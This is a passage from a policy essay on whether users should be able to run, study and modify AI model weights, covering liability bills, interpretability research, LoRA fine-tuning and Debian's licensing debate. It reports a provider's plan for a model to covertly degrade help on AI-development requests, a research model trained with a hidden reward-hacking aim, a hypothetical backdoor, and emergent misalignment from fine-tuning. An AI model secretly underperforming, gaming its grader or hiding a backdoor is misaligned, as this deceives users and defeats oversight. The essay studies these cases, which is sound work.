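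The burden of proof also matters a great deal. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). This rule would favor users, because a developer could release a model unless the government proved it dangerous. Safety advocates were angry, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

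By December, members of Congress had proposed three stricter bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The White House's voluntary scheme leaves out open-weight models, which Amodei thinks may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models to the scheme.

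### Mike Masnick's criticism

Mike Masnick, who writes about technology policy, answered Amodei two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He accepted that Amodei opposed a ban but thought Amodei's other proposals would remove the conditions that make good open models possible.

Masnick's best point is about distillation, which Amodei wants the government to deter. If tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, Masnick wrote, a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. This seems right about weapons and cyberattacks. But Amodei mainly wants the crackdown because he fears that authoritarian governments will overtake the United States in AI, whether or not they release their models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says this may be correct as American policy but "is not a safety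 argument". It is also unrelated to what users may do to a model they already have, though a crackdown could leave them with fewer good models to modify.

Masnick also feared that mandatory testing would turn into box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. Exempting weaker models would protect a university department but not a new company whose first model is strong. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has gone further and accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet.

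The leaked bill does not fit this accusation very well, because a company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to draft weak rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complained mainly that the bill was weak, and thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. Anthropic's critics therefore agree that it is protecting its business, but disagree about whether strict or lax rules would do that. Amodei could be right about biological weapons in either case.

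On security, Masnick relied on the history of open-source software, where flaws get fixed sooner because more people can find them. But users of open-source software want its flaws fixed, whereas an attacker with a copy of an AI model can use it to find flaws in other people's systems and has no wish to see them fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, while open models can at most put the two sides on equal terms.

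Microsoft's experience supports this. Anthropic gave the company early access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws. In April 2026, Mythos found 90 critical bugs in the document-sharing program SharePoint. According to a ProPublica report that appeared on Techdirt, engineers were told to fix what they could by 31 May, when Microsoft expected everyone else to catch up. An immediate open release of Mythos would have removed that head start.

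Provider control also has drawbacks, and one became public in June. Anthropic had written in the technical documentation for Fable that the model would detect requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the limits visible. A provider that can block work on a virus can also secretly give worse help to a potential competitor, and a test before release would not necessarily prevent this. Having the weights would protect users, but so would a right to be told about such limits, a protective right that is much easier to grant.

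### The argument from liability

Consumer groups have mostly asked for duties on AI companies, not for rights over their models. In September 2026, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen were among those who signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They did not mention a right to modify models. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* likewise focuses on providers' duties.

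None of these groups says that letting users modify models would be a mistake. The following argument is a reconstruction from what they ask for:

1. People whom an AI system harms should be able to hold someone responsible.
2. That should be whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. This is usually the provider, which controls the model, its filters and its updates.
3. If users can change the model, the provider can blame their changes, and the injured person has to find out who caused the harm.
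4. Most people will never alter a model, so they need safe default settings more than they need access to its internals.
5. A charter should therefore leave control with the provider and make it answer for the results.

The clearest textual support for the second step comes from an AI safety group rather than a consumer organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Its stated reason is that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. That would not be quite true of a developer that had published all of these.

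The same bill shows that lawmakers can deal with the third step. Suppose a slimming club fine-tunes an advanced open-weight model to give stricter diet advice, and a member who follows the advice ends up in hospital. The developer could escape liability by proving that the club had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. But routine fine-tuning would not count, and neither would any change the developer should have known the release would enable. If a court found the model defective and both the developer and the club had contributed to the harm, the member could recover full damages from either.

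This helps the injured member but gives developers a strong reason not to release weights. They would remain liable for many changes made by strangers, with no records of what those strangers did. Critics raised the same objection to California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. An article on Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* page warned that developers would keep their models closed rather than risk paying for other people's harmful modifications.

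Congress has also received a proposal for the opposite bargain. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits in return for disclosing how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). A similar law could protect developers who release weights, but then the slimming club's member might be able to sue only the club, which might have no money.

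A provider's control does not guarantee that a court will hold it responsible, either. In July 2026 a federal appeals court considered Perplexity's shopping assistant, which Amazon said had entered its site without permission. According to Techdirt, the court viewed the assistant as a tool and the user as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The case concerned a law against hacking, and injury claims follow different rules. Still, people who want providers to pay will probably need new legislation, such as the proposed CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

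The fourth step is true but is a weak argument against a right to modify. Most drivers want good brakes and will never replace them, but that is no reason to stop the few who would. Safe defaults conflict with the right only if being able to change them leaves someone worse off. That could be a third party, or a gambler who is glad for months that a chatbot refuses to discuss betting and then retrains it to do so. The argument from liability is therefore much stronger against sharing a modified model with the public than against changing one's own copy.

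### Training costs and trade secrets

A duty to publish would also affect developers' income. Suppose a company spent a billion dollars training a model and then had to release the weights. Another company could offer the same model the next day for little more than the cost of running it, and the developer would struggle to earn the billion back. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depend on selling access to closed models.

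Compulsory publication would also permanently end trade secret protection for whatever is published, because the law protects a secret only while its owner keeps it. Publishing the weights alone would reveal a model's size and layout but not the full method used to build it. Publishing the training data and code as well, as the Free Software Foundation demands, would expose far more.

Free software met similar objections. Koster, arguing against free virtual worlds, worried about who would pay programmers to write software that anyone could copy. Companies still made money from support, hosting and hardware, and Masnick points out that much of the internet came to run on Linux, a free operating system. EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, makes a similar case about AI. Hundreds of researchers at different institutions have pooled their skills and computers to train large models,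 which other people can then fine-tune at a fraction of the original cost.

These precedents show that openness can be profitable for those who choose it, but not that a company could survive having to give away a model it had planned to sell. Training a model also takes a very large sum of money before there is anything to share, whereas volunteers can write a program a little at a time.

Developers' moral case is weaker than their economic one. Mishcon de Reya notes how odd it is for companies accused of training on pirated books to complain that others take their models' outputs. But even a developer that has treated authors badly needs some way to pay for its next model. It needs less income from any particular model as that model ages. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-4o for well over a year before retiring it, although free copies might still draw some customers away from its successors.

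### A weak model and a strong one

Amodei's argument depends on the model, while the argument from liability depends on the user and on who else might be harmed, so the two can lead to opposite conclusions. If a fifteen-year-old wanted to retrain an old companion chatbot, Amodei's tests would probably exempt the model, and he would regard its weights as a public good. Consumer groups, however, would want a company to stay in control of the chatbot and be responsible for what it said to the child.

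Suppose a hospital wants to retrain one of the strongest models to read scans. It has lawyers, insurance and security staff, and an injured patient would know whom to sue, so the argument from liability has little force. If the model had failed its tests, Amodei's argument would still rule out giving the hospital the weights, because a dishonest employee could copy them, and if the copy were used to cause a pandemic, damages could not undo the harm.

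The two approaches also differ over models that pass their tests. Amodei would let the developer release the weights after a good result. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, complying with regulations "does not by itself defeat liability", so a developer could pass every test and still have to pay for harm caused by a version someone else modified. A charter that adopted both rules would permit people to modify weaker models but give developers good reason not to release them.

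## Whether model weights can play the part of source code

Both sides of the argument tend to assume that people who have a model's weights can study and change the model. The free software movement never assumed this about an ordinary program's executable file, which is why it asked for the source code as well. Weights don't fit either category well, because they are as easy to copy as an executable and at least as hard to read, yet people routinely change them without the developer's help.

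### Running and copying

The freedoms to run a program and to redistribute copies (freedoms 0 and 2) largely apply to model weights too. Weights can be copied exactly, and the inference code that runs them is an ordinary program. If the licence allows it and their computers are powerful enough, someone who downloaded an open-weight model in 2023 can still run it today and give a copy to a friend, without either of them knowing what any of the weights mean.

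The copy might still disappoint people who knew the model through a chat service. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o's weights, the #keep4o users would have received the model without ChatGPT's system prompt or filters, so its manner might have seemed slightly unfamiliar. They could have written a new system prompt, though probably not an identical one.

### Why a weight matrix is hard to read

A source file contains names, comments and rules. Someone who has never seen a program can guess what a line such as "if age < 18, show warning" does.

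A language model contains no such line. Each layer takes a list of numbers and multiplies it by a grid of weights (a weight matrix). Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, y₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + …, so a single weight only sets how much one input counts towards one output. A weight would be readable if every input stood for one thing, such as the user's age. But training fits more concepts into a layer's list than it has numbers by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. Whatever makes a model cautious with teenagers is probably spread across many weights that also help with recipes and French verbs.

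Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded which of the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write the rule. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". A weight passed only if its rule also worked on ten batches of text not used to write it. In two small, ordinary models, 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights passed.

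The same test, counting only the nonzero weights, gave 15% and 9.6% for two models whose developers had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly reports that the part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary ones that predicted text about equally well. Developers can therefore make a model easier to read, but they have to decide to do so before training. A user who receives an ordinary model cannot get the same clarity by zeroing most of its weights, because the model would stop working.

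### What researchers can recover from weights

Single weights may be the wrong unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into simpler pieces that add up to the original. They found about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed about 205, or 2%, at any one point in a text. Many of the pieces had a recognisable function. One responded to words like "there" and "it" when a form of "to be" was likely to follow, and others helped to close brackets.

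This is the nearest thing yet to a listing of a language model's code, but it leaves a lot out. When the researchers ran the model with only the pieces that their method marked as relevant, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. They could also change its output drastically by searching for the worst combination of supposedly irrelevant pieces to switch off. The model is about a thousandth the size of the larger Apertus. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that people use in practice, so size may not be the main obstacle for long.

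Another approach is to have an AI model read the weights. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain text and asked what the networks did. The model also repaired networks and wrote new ones, so they called the method weight-space programming. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, setting the grading rules in advance and adding untrained networks as a check. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. Given networks of about 13,600 weights that had learned to play Atari games, it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It also correctly identified, in all six attempts, which of two fine-tuned versions of a small Google model had learned to flatter people.

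Claude did much worse when Kundu asked what data a network had learned from. Three small language models had trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. Kundu concludes that Claude could recognise familiar structures in the weights but fell back on likely guesses about the data. These experiments are only weeks old and the models used to read weights are improving quickly, so reading larger networks this way may soon become practical. But even a better model can only find what the weights preserve, and they preserve the training data very imperfectly.

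People with the weights can also run the model and examine what it computes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the activations and a second copy learns to reconstruct them from the description, so a description scores well if it contains enough information for the second copy to succeed.

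Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. The model did odd things, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, because it had learned that the system grading its answers would reward them. An AI investigator using the tool uncovered this aim in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions are sometimes false, so its researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. A user with the same tool would get useful leads about a model's behaviour, but would miss this hidden aim more than eight times out of ten.

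### What only the training data and checkpoints can show

The same experiment shows how much easier the job is with the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also let the investigator search the model's early training texts, which included invented documents about the grading system's biases. The investigator often found them almost at once, and the tool for reading activations added nothing. But when the researchers added the examples from later training, the investigator mostly searched those and did worse.

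An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Its activations suggested that it represented the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. An outsider with only the weights might have noticed that the model misrepresented the user, but could not have found the examples that caused it.

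In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried a slightly easier task than reconstructing a model's training data from its weights. They used a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to search a large collection of public web text for documents that would produce a similar change. A model trained on these documents sorted news stories correctly 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the benchmark they were trying to match. The method is therefore a decent way to build a substitute model, but it is much less useful to an outsider who wants to know what the original developer did, because different documents can teach the same skill.

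Some research also needs checkpoints from partway through training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wanted to see how a model learns and forgets a fact. They used OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the data, the code and the checkpoints. The experiment went as follows:

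1. They wrote passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the model could not have met them before.
2. They took checkpoints of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from early, middle and late in training, and resumed training on the original data.
3. Every 100 steps they replaced part of the data with the new passages. The model saw some passages ten times in the same words, some ten times in different words, and some only once.
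4. After each step they measured how probable the model considered the right ending to test sentences. There were 1,800 of these, some copied from the passages, some reworded, and some that required combining several facts.

The probability of the right ending jumped after each exposure and then sank as the model trained on other text. The researchers measured how much of the gain was left after t steps:

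R(t) = (score at t − score before the first exposure) / (peak score − score before the first exposure)

R fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The line's slope measures the speed of forgetting. For word-for-word recall in the 7-billion-parameter model's middle checkpoint, the slope was 0.25 after identical repeats and 0.21 after rewordings. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a late checkpoint gained no more than an early one.

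From these results, the researchers suggest that a model never properly learns a fact that appears too rarely, because it forgets each exposure before the next. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to know about a small town in Wales should include many differently worded texts about it rather than repeat one text. Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers, told Ai2 in *Studying how models learn* (2025) that other good models "do not release anything about what data they were trained on", even when their weights are open. Nobody could have run this experiment on Llama 4, for example, because the experiment required resuming the original training with a single known change.

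Many authors want to know whether a company trained a model on their work, and a more recent experiment concerns this question. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. Ai2 had released a model from the same stage, trained on the same data in the same order, so the researchers could compare two models that differed in little except the added documents.

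Even with this ideal comparison, they could rarely tell whether the model had trained on a particular document once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out of training, their main method identified 3.8% of those included, and their best refinement, which used a separate threshold for each kind of document, identified 31.4%. They did much better at detecting whether the model had trained on a set of documents, where thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection. They needed 87 pairs if they compared the model only with the published checkpoint from before this stage.

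A novelist with one short story in the training data therefore has little hope of proving from the weights that the story was included. If the developer published the data, the novelist could search for it. This part of freedom 1 depends almost entirely on the data, and it would matter to many people who never use the model.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Weights are most like source code in that people can modify them. To fine-tune a model, someone collects examples of the replies they want. The training code calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of those replies, adjusts the weights slightly to make the replies more likely, and repeats this many times. Nobody has to know which parts of the model produce the behaviour.

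Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so people often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) credits to Hu and colleagues (2022). It leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns and reduces the 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and turns those 8 numbers into 4,096 outputs. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W.

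At two bytes per number, the correction takes up about 131 kilobytes, compared with 33.6 megabytes for W. People can publish A and B as a separate file, and anyone with the same original model can add the correction or remove it. This makes it similar to a patch, the short file of changes that programmers send each other. But BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it to W usually changes nearly all of the 16.8 million weights slightly.

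### Why a change to the weights is not like a patch

A patch to a program shows which lines the programmer removed and added. If someone sends the maintainers of GNU Emacs a patch described as a menu fix, the maintainers can check whether it also deletes files. An expert who opens a LoRA file sees only grids of decimals. The expert can ask what data the sender used, but cannot confirm the answer by reading the file.

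This weakens freedom 3, the freedom to share modified versions. Sending someone a modified model is easy, but the recipient has to trust the sender or test the model themselves. *Explain why freedom matters here*, a comment on Debian's development site, gives the example of a back door in a model that checks people's identity. It might go unnoticed until someone tried the one input that the model always accepts. Malicious programmers hide back doors in source code too, as the attack on xz-utils showed, but reviewers can at least read the code.

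Understanding part of a model does not necessarily help people change it, either. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of their 10,000 pieces by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". This worked, with some side effects on other text. They then trained LoRA corrections to do the same thing. One trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both in the surrounding words and across the whole dataset. One trained on only ten had fewer in the surrounding words but more across the dataset. The researchers describe the test as preliminary and admit that they picked an easy case. Even so, with enough examples, training without any insight into the model worked better than an edit based on the best insight available.

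AI models can now make such edits too, with mixed results. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on a set of mathematics problems from 6.7% to between 51% and 58% without any training. This was less like a programmer fixing a bug than the gain suggests, because all the edits worked on the model's last step, where it chooses the next word. They made its choices more random, which accounts for about a third of the gain, and changed how readily it wrote "Wait" or stopped reasoning. No edit helped a model that rarely got stuck in loops.

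Two other studies from November 2026 also found limits. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that AI-written edits could match fine-tuning on the same examples but did worse when the wording of the task changed. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set leading models 42 tasks and concluded that they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Kundu's success with Qwen suggests that the conclusion about patching is a little too strong. Still, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) sensibly notes that an edit which raises a test score may come from search rather than understanding. Users who want reliable changes are better off with fine-tuning for now.

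### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The most worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. For instance, a model trained on careless medical advice might also start recommending reckless investments. (Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, which is a separate problem and mainly a danger to other people.) *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment even with rank-1 LoRA corrections. For the matrix above, that would mean training only 8,192 numbers.

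It is unclear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only 2, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect was concentrated in the largest models. A 2025 study found bad answers well under 1% of the time, but still about ten times as often as before fine-tuning. The experiments also generally use examples chosen to be harmful, so they give less reason for concern to a teacher who fine-tunes a model on good Welsh conversation. However, the 2025 study also found a significant increase in bad answers with training examples that were supposed to be harmless.

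The teacher could not find the problem by inspecting the weights, so they would have to test for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives some idea of how much testing this takes. Its benchmark tests each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, as well as general ability, coherence and refusals, before and after fine-tuning. It then repeats the comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless examples of the same kind. Without these comparisons, a tester could easily blame the fine-tuning for faults that the model already had.

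A patch to one part of a program can break another, so programmers test their patches too. But they can look up which parts use the code they changed and concentrate on testing those, whereas a fault from fine-tuning could turn up in any conversation.

### Where weights are easier to change than a program

Despite these problems, someone with only a model's weights is in a much better position than someone with only a program's executable. A skilled person who wants to change how a program sorts a list, but doesn't have the source code, has to work out what thousands of machine instructions do, and one wrong change can crash the program. A less skilled person can make a model answer more briefly by writing a few hundred short answers and running standard fine-tuning software. Small changes to the weights rarely break a model completely.

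Users who modify a model's weights use much the same method as its developer, since fine-tuning a chatbot adds another round to the company's own fine-tuning. By contrast, nobody can rewrite an executable with the tools its developer used to write the source. This similarity in method is the best argument for treating weights as a kind of source code, and it holds no matter how unreadable the weights are.

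### The dispute over the preferred form for modification

The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. If the weights are the preferred form for changing a model, then a developer who releases them under a free licence has released the source. If the training data is the preferred form, the weights are more like an executable.

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition treats the weights, the code and information about the training data together as the preferred form for modifying a model. The developer must describe all the training data, including any that cannot be shared, and explain where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. They must also list any data that is publicly available or on sale and say where to get it. The same requirements apply to a release of weights alone, so weights without this information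 do not count as "Open Source weights", whatever their licence.

In September 2026, when hundreds of companies were defending open weights, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) restated the case for open source. Katie Steen-James, who wrote it, accepts that users of open-weight models can run them privately, choose a host and fine-tune them. But she writes that open weights limit people's ability to modify a model and that people "cannot fully *study* it". She gives the example of a user who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer, and cites the OLMo experiment with invented facts as the kind of research that openness makes possible.

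She is right about studying models, but the OLMo experiment supports a stricter rule than her organisation's. Chang and colleagues needed the actual data, in order, and the checkpoints. The Open Source AI Definition accepts a description in place of data that nobody may share, and mentions checkpoints only as something a developer "might include". A model could therefore meet the definition and still not allow this experiment. Her claim about modifying models is true only of changes that require retraining from scratch, and most people who modify models want smaller changes.

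Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, considered the stricter rule in 2025. Programs must meet its Free Software Guidelines to go in "main", the section of its archive that makes up the official system. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal by Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, that a model released without its original training data or training program should fail the guidelines, even if its licence is free. This would keep such models out of main, but the proposal left open whether Debian could offer them in its "non-free" section. Eight other developers seconded it. Debian's notes on the proposal acknowledge that some of these models may satisfy the Open Source AI Definition, so the two standards differ. The Free Software Foundation's criteria are closer to Zhou's stricter standard.

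*Explain why freedom matters here*, the comment about back doors, also argues for requiring the data. Its example is software that moderates comments. A community that talks openly about sex and a website for children would want very different rules, and according to the comment, either one would be "effectively starting over" to change them without the training data and script. This argument was stronger before fine-tuning became routine, since either community could now train a general model on a few thousand of its own decisions. The comment is more convincing when it says that people cannot tell what a model does by inspecting it and need the data to find out.

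Other Debian members thought the weights were the preferred form. Ilu, a participant in the discussion, reported hearing this from several people who work in machine learning. Stoutner (2025) replied that training data is "one of the preferred forms" and that Debian should require it for main, but would allow models without it in non-free. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, complained that the proposal didn't explain how a good large model should be licensed. Storing the training data would also be difficult. Banaei and colleagues had to search about nine terabytes of text to check their documents against OLMo 2's training data, and few volunteer archives would want to store that much for every model.

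The project never voted on the question. In early May, less than three weeks after the formal discussion began, Zhou withdrew the proposal because the community was "underprepared to vote". A few days earlier, Zhou (2025) had said on the mailing list that the proposal was mature but that possible rivals to it were not. Hartman (2025), who had drafted one of those rivals, withdrew it too, to avoid a vote "we are not ready for". Allbery (2025) admitted that members, himself included, had not thought the matter through as well as they had believed.

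In August 2026, Debian voted on whether its contributors may use language models in their work. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* reports that the vote left the existing guidelines unchanged. Debian's members still haven't ruled on whether the weights are enough for a developer to put a model in main.

### Which form suits which purpose

Stoutner's phrase "one of the preferred forms" is probably the best answer given. Which form of an AI model people prefer to work on depends on the change they want to make. The Apertus team made its new version by continuing from the old weights. To learn why Claude was answering in Russian, Anthropic had to find the faulty training examples. Developers who have everything use both the weights and the training data, whereas a programmer who has the source code rarely needs to work on the executable.

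Those who say weights can serve as source code are right when the aim is to adapt a model. A clinic that wants a model to write plainer letters, or a teacher who wants one that is better at Welsh, needs the weights, the inference code and enough documentation to fine-tune the model properly. The original training data would help with some changes, such as removing a bias that runs through everything the model learned. But few people would make such changes, and a charter that made modification depend on having the data would hold back other useful changes.

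Zhou's side is right about Debian's main archive. Debian promises its users that it can inspect and repair whatever is in main, for years and without the original developer. It cannot keep that promise for a model if it cannot rebuild the model or trace its faults. The strict rule also does little harm there, because people can still get the model elsewhere. A law that applied the same rule to every provider would leave people without that alternative if a provider withdrew its model to protect private data.

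The Open Source Initiative's definition is a reasonable standard for labeling a model open source. People can learn much more about a model that meets it than they could from the weights alone, and a hospital can meet it without publishing its patients' records. The definition falls short for research that needs the exact training data. A charter could meet some of that need without giving everyone a copy of the data. The novelist who wants to know whether a company used her story needs an honest search of the training data, which the company could run for her or let an independent body run. Chang and colleagues would have needed far more than a search, and research like theirs still has no good substitute for a model whose developers publish everything.

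## Whether ordinary users could make use of the right

People who know how to modify a model can make most of the changes they want if they have its weights. But a teacher who has never trained a model gains little from permission to retrain one. If only programmers could use a right to modify models, it would be strange to put it in a charter for everyone.

Open-source software may be a precedent for a right that ordinary users can't readily use. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that the open-source movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead.

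### Whom open source freed

In the early decades of computing, customers were often laboratories or large organisations that wrote their own programs for the machines they bought. The manufacturer often supplied source code to start from. Later, AT&T licensed Unix, an operating system written at its Bell Labs, to university departments for $150 to $800, and the departments altered it to suit their work. Source code was useful to most of these users because they could program, but it was much less useful to the people who later bought computers to write letters.

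Kelkar cites the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, who declared in 2013 that "there is no free software" and that the problem it had solved remained. Kelty's earlier book *Two Bits* (2008) described free software as a set of practices rather than a kind of program. On that view, it mainly frees the people who take part. Kelkar doesn't call this a betrayal, because the world changed around open source. But supporters of open weights also have different aims, and Kelkar thinks they need to decide whom they want to free.

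Free software advocates reply that people benefit from freedoms that others exercise for them. Audrey Tang gives the example of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, including in cars and fridges. Hardly any of the owners have heard of it, but they benefit when somebody fixes it. When the company behind the database Redis changed its licence in March 2024, other developers started a separate version called Valkey. Customers who disliked the new terms could switch without writing any code.

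Kelkar is right about who exercises the freedoms, and the reply is right that many more people can benefit. But they benefit only as long as somebody does the repairs. According to Tang, the attack on xz-utils got as far as it did partly because the project's maintainer was overworked.

### Who does this work for AI models

Hosting firms run open-weight models for people who lack the hardware. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such firm, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Customers unhappy with one firm can usually find the same model at another.

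Makers of local-model tools help people run models on their own computers. Much of their work is quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that three groups that repackage models in this way, including one around the program LM Studio, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Someone using a program like LM Studio can choose a model from a list and start typing, because somebody else has already converted it.

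Many people also share fine-tuned versions. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, including over 113,000 built on Alibaba's Qwen family. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each, but a model for Welsh teachers, for example, doesn't need a large audience to be useful.

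Auditors who want to trace a model's bias to its training data on behalf of other users can do so for a shrinking share of the models people download. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data received 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

Download counts are a rough guide because they show that intermediaries are active but not how many ordinary people they help. Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report* that automated systems repeatedly download the same small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers is counted only once.

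AI intermediaries also have costs that curl's volunteers do not. A fix to curl costs almost nothing to copy or run, but somebody has to pay for computing every time a large model answers a question. Public AI's *If open source is to win, it must go public* says that weights alone are unusable to all but "a small elite", and calls for public infrastructure to complement them. Its claim about weights is fair for the largest models but too pessimistic about small ones, which people can run on a laptop.

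Modified models also go out of date quickly. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. A correction made by fine-tuning works only with the weights it was trained on, so a volunteer who maintains a Welsh version has to retrain and retest it whenever users move to a new model.

### The cost of running, fine-tuning and training

The main obstacle to running a model at home is memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. One with 70 billion takes up 35 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up 500. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need about 1,400. Some large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, but the computer still has to store them all. Kimi K2, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters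 for each token.

People mostly download models they can run. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. The median size in Longpre and colleagues' data, which also cover image and speech models, was 406 million parameters in 2025.

For training, a common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

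Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷, one 200,000th as many.

The costs below are based on these figures and assume that a rented data-centre chip costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Both are round numbers for illustration, and doubling the rent would double every cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated the operation counts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

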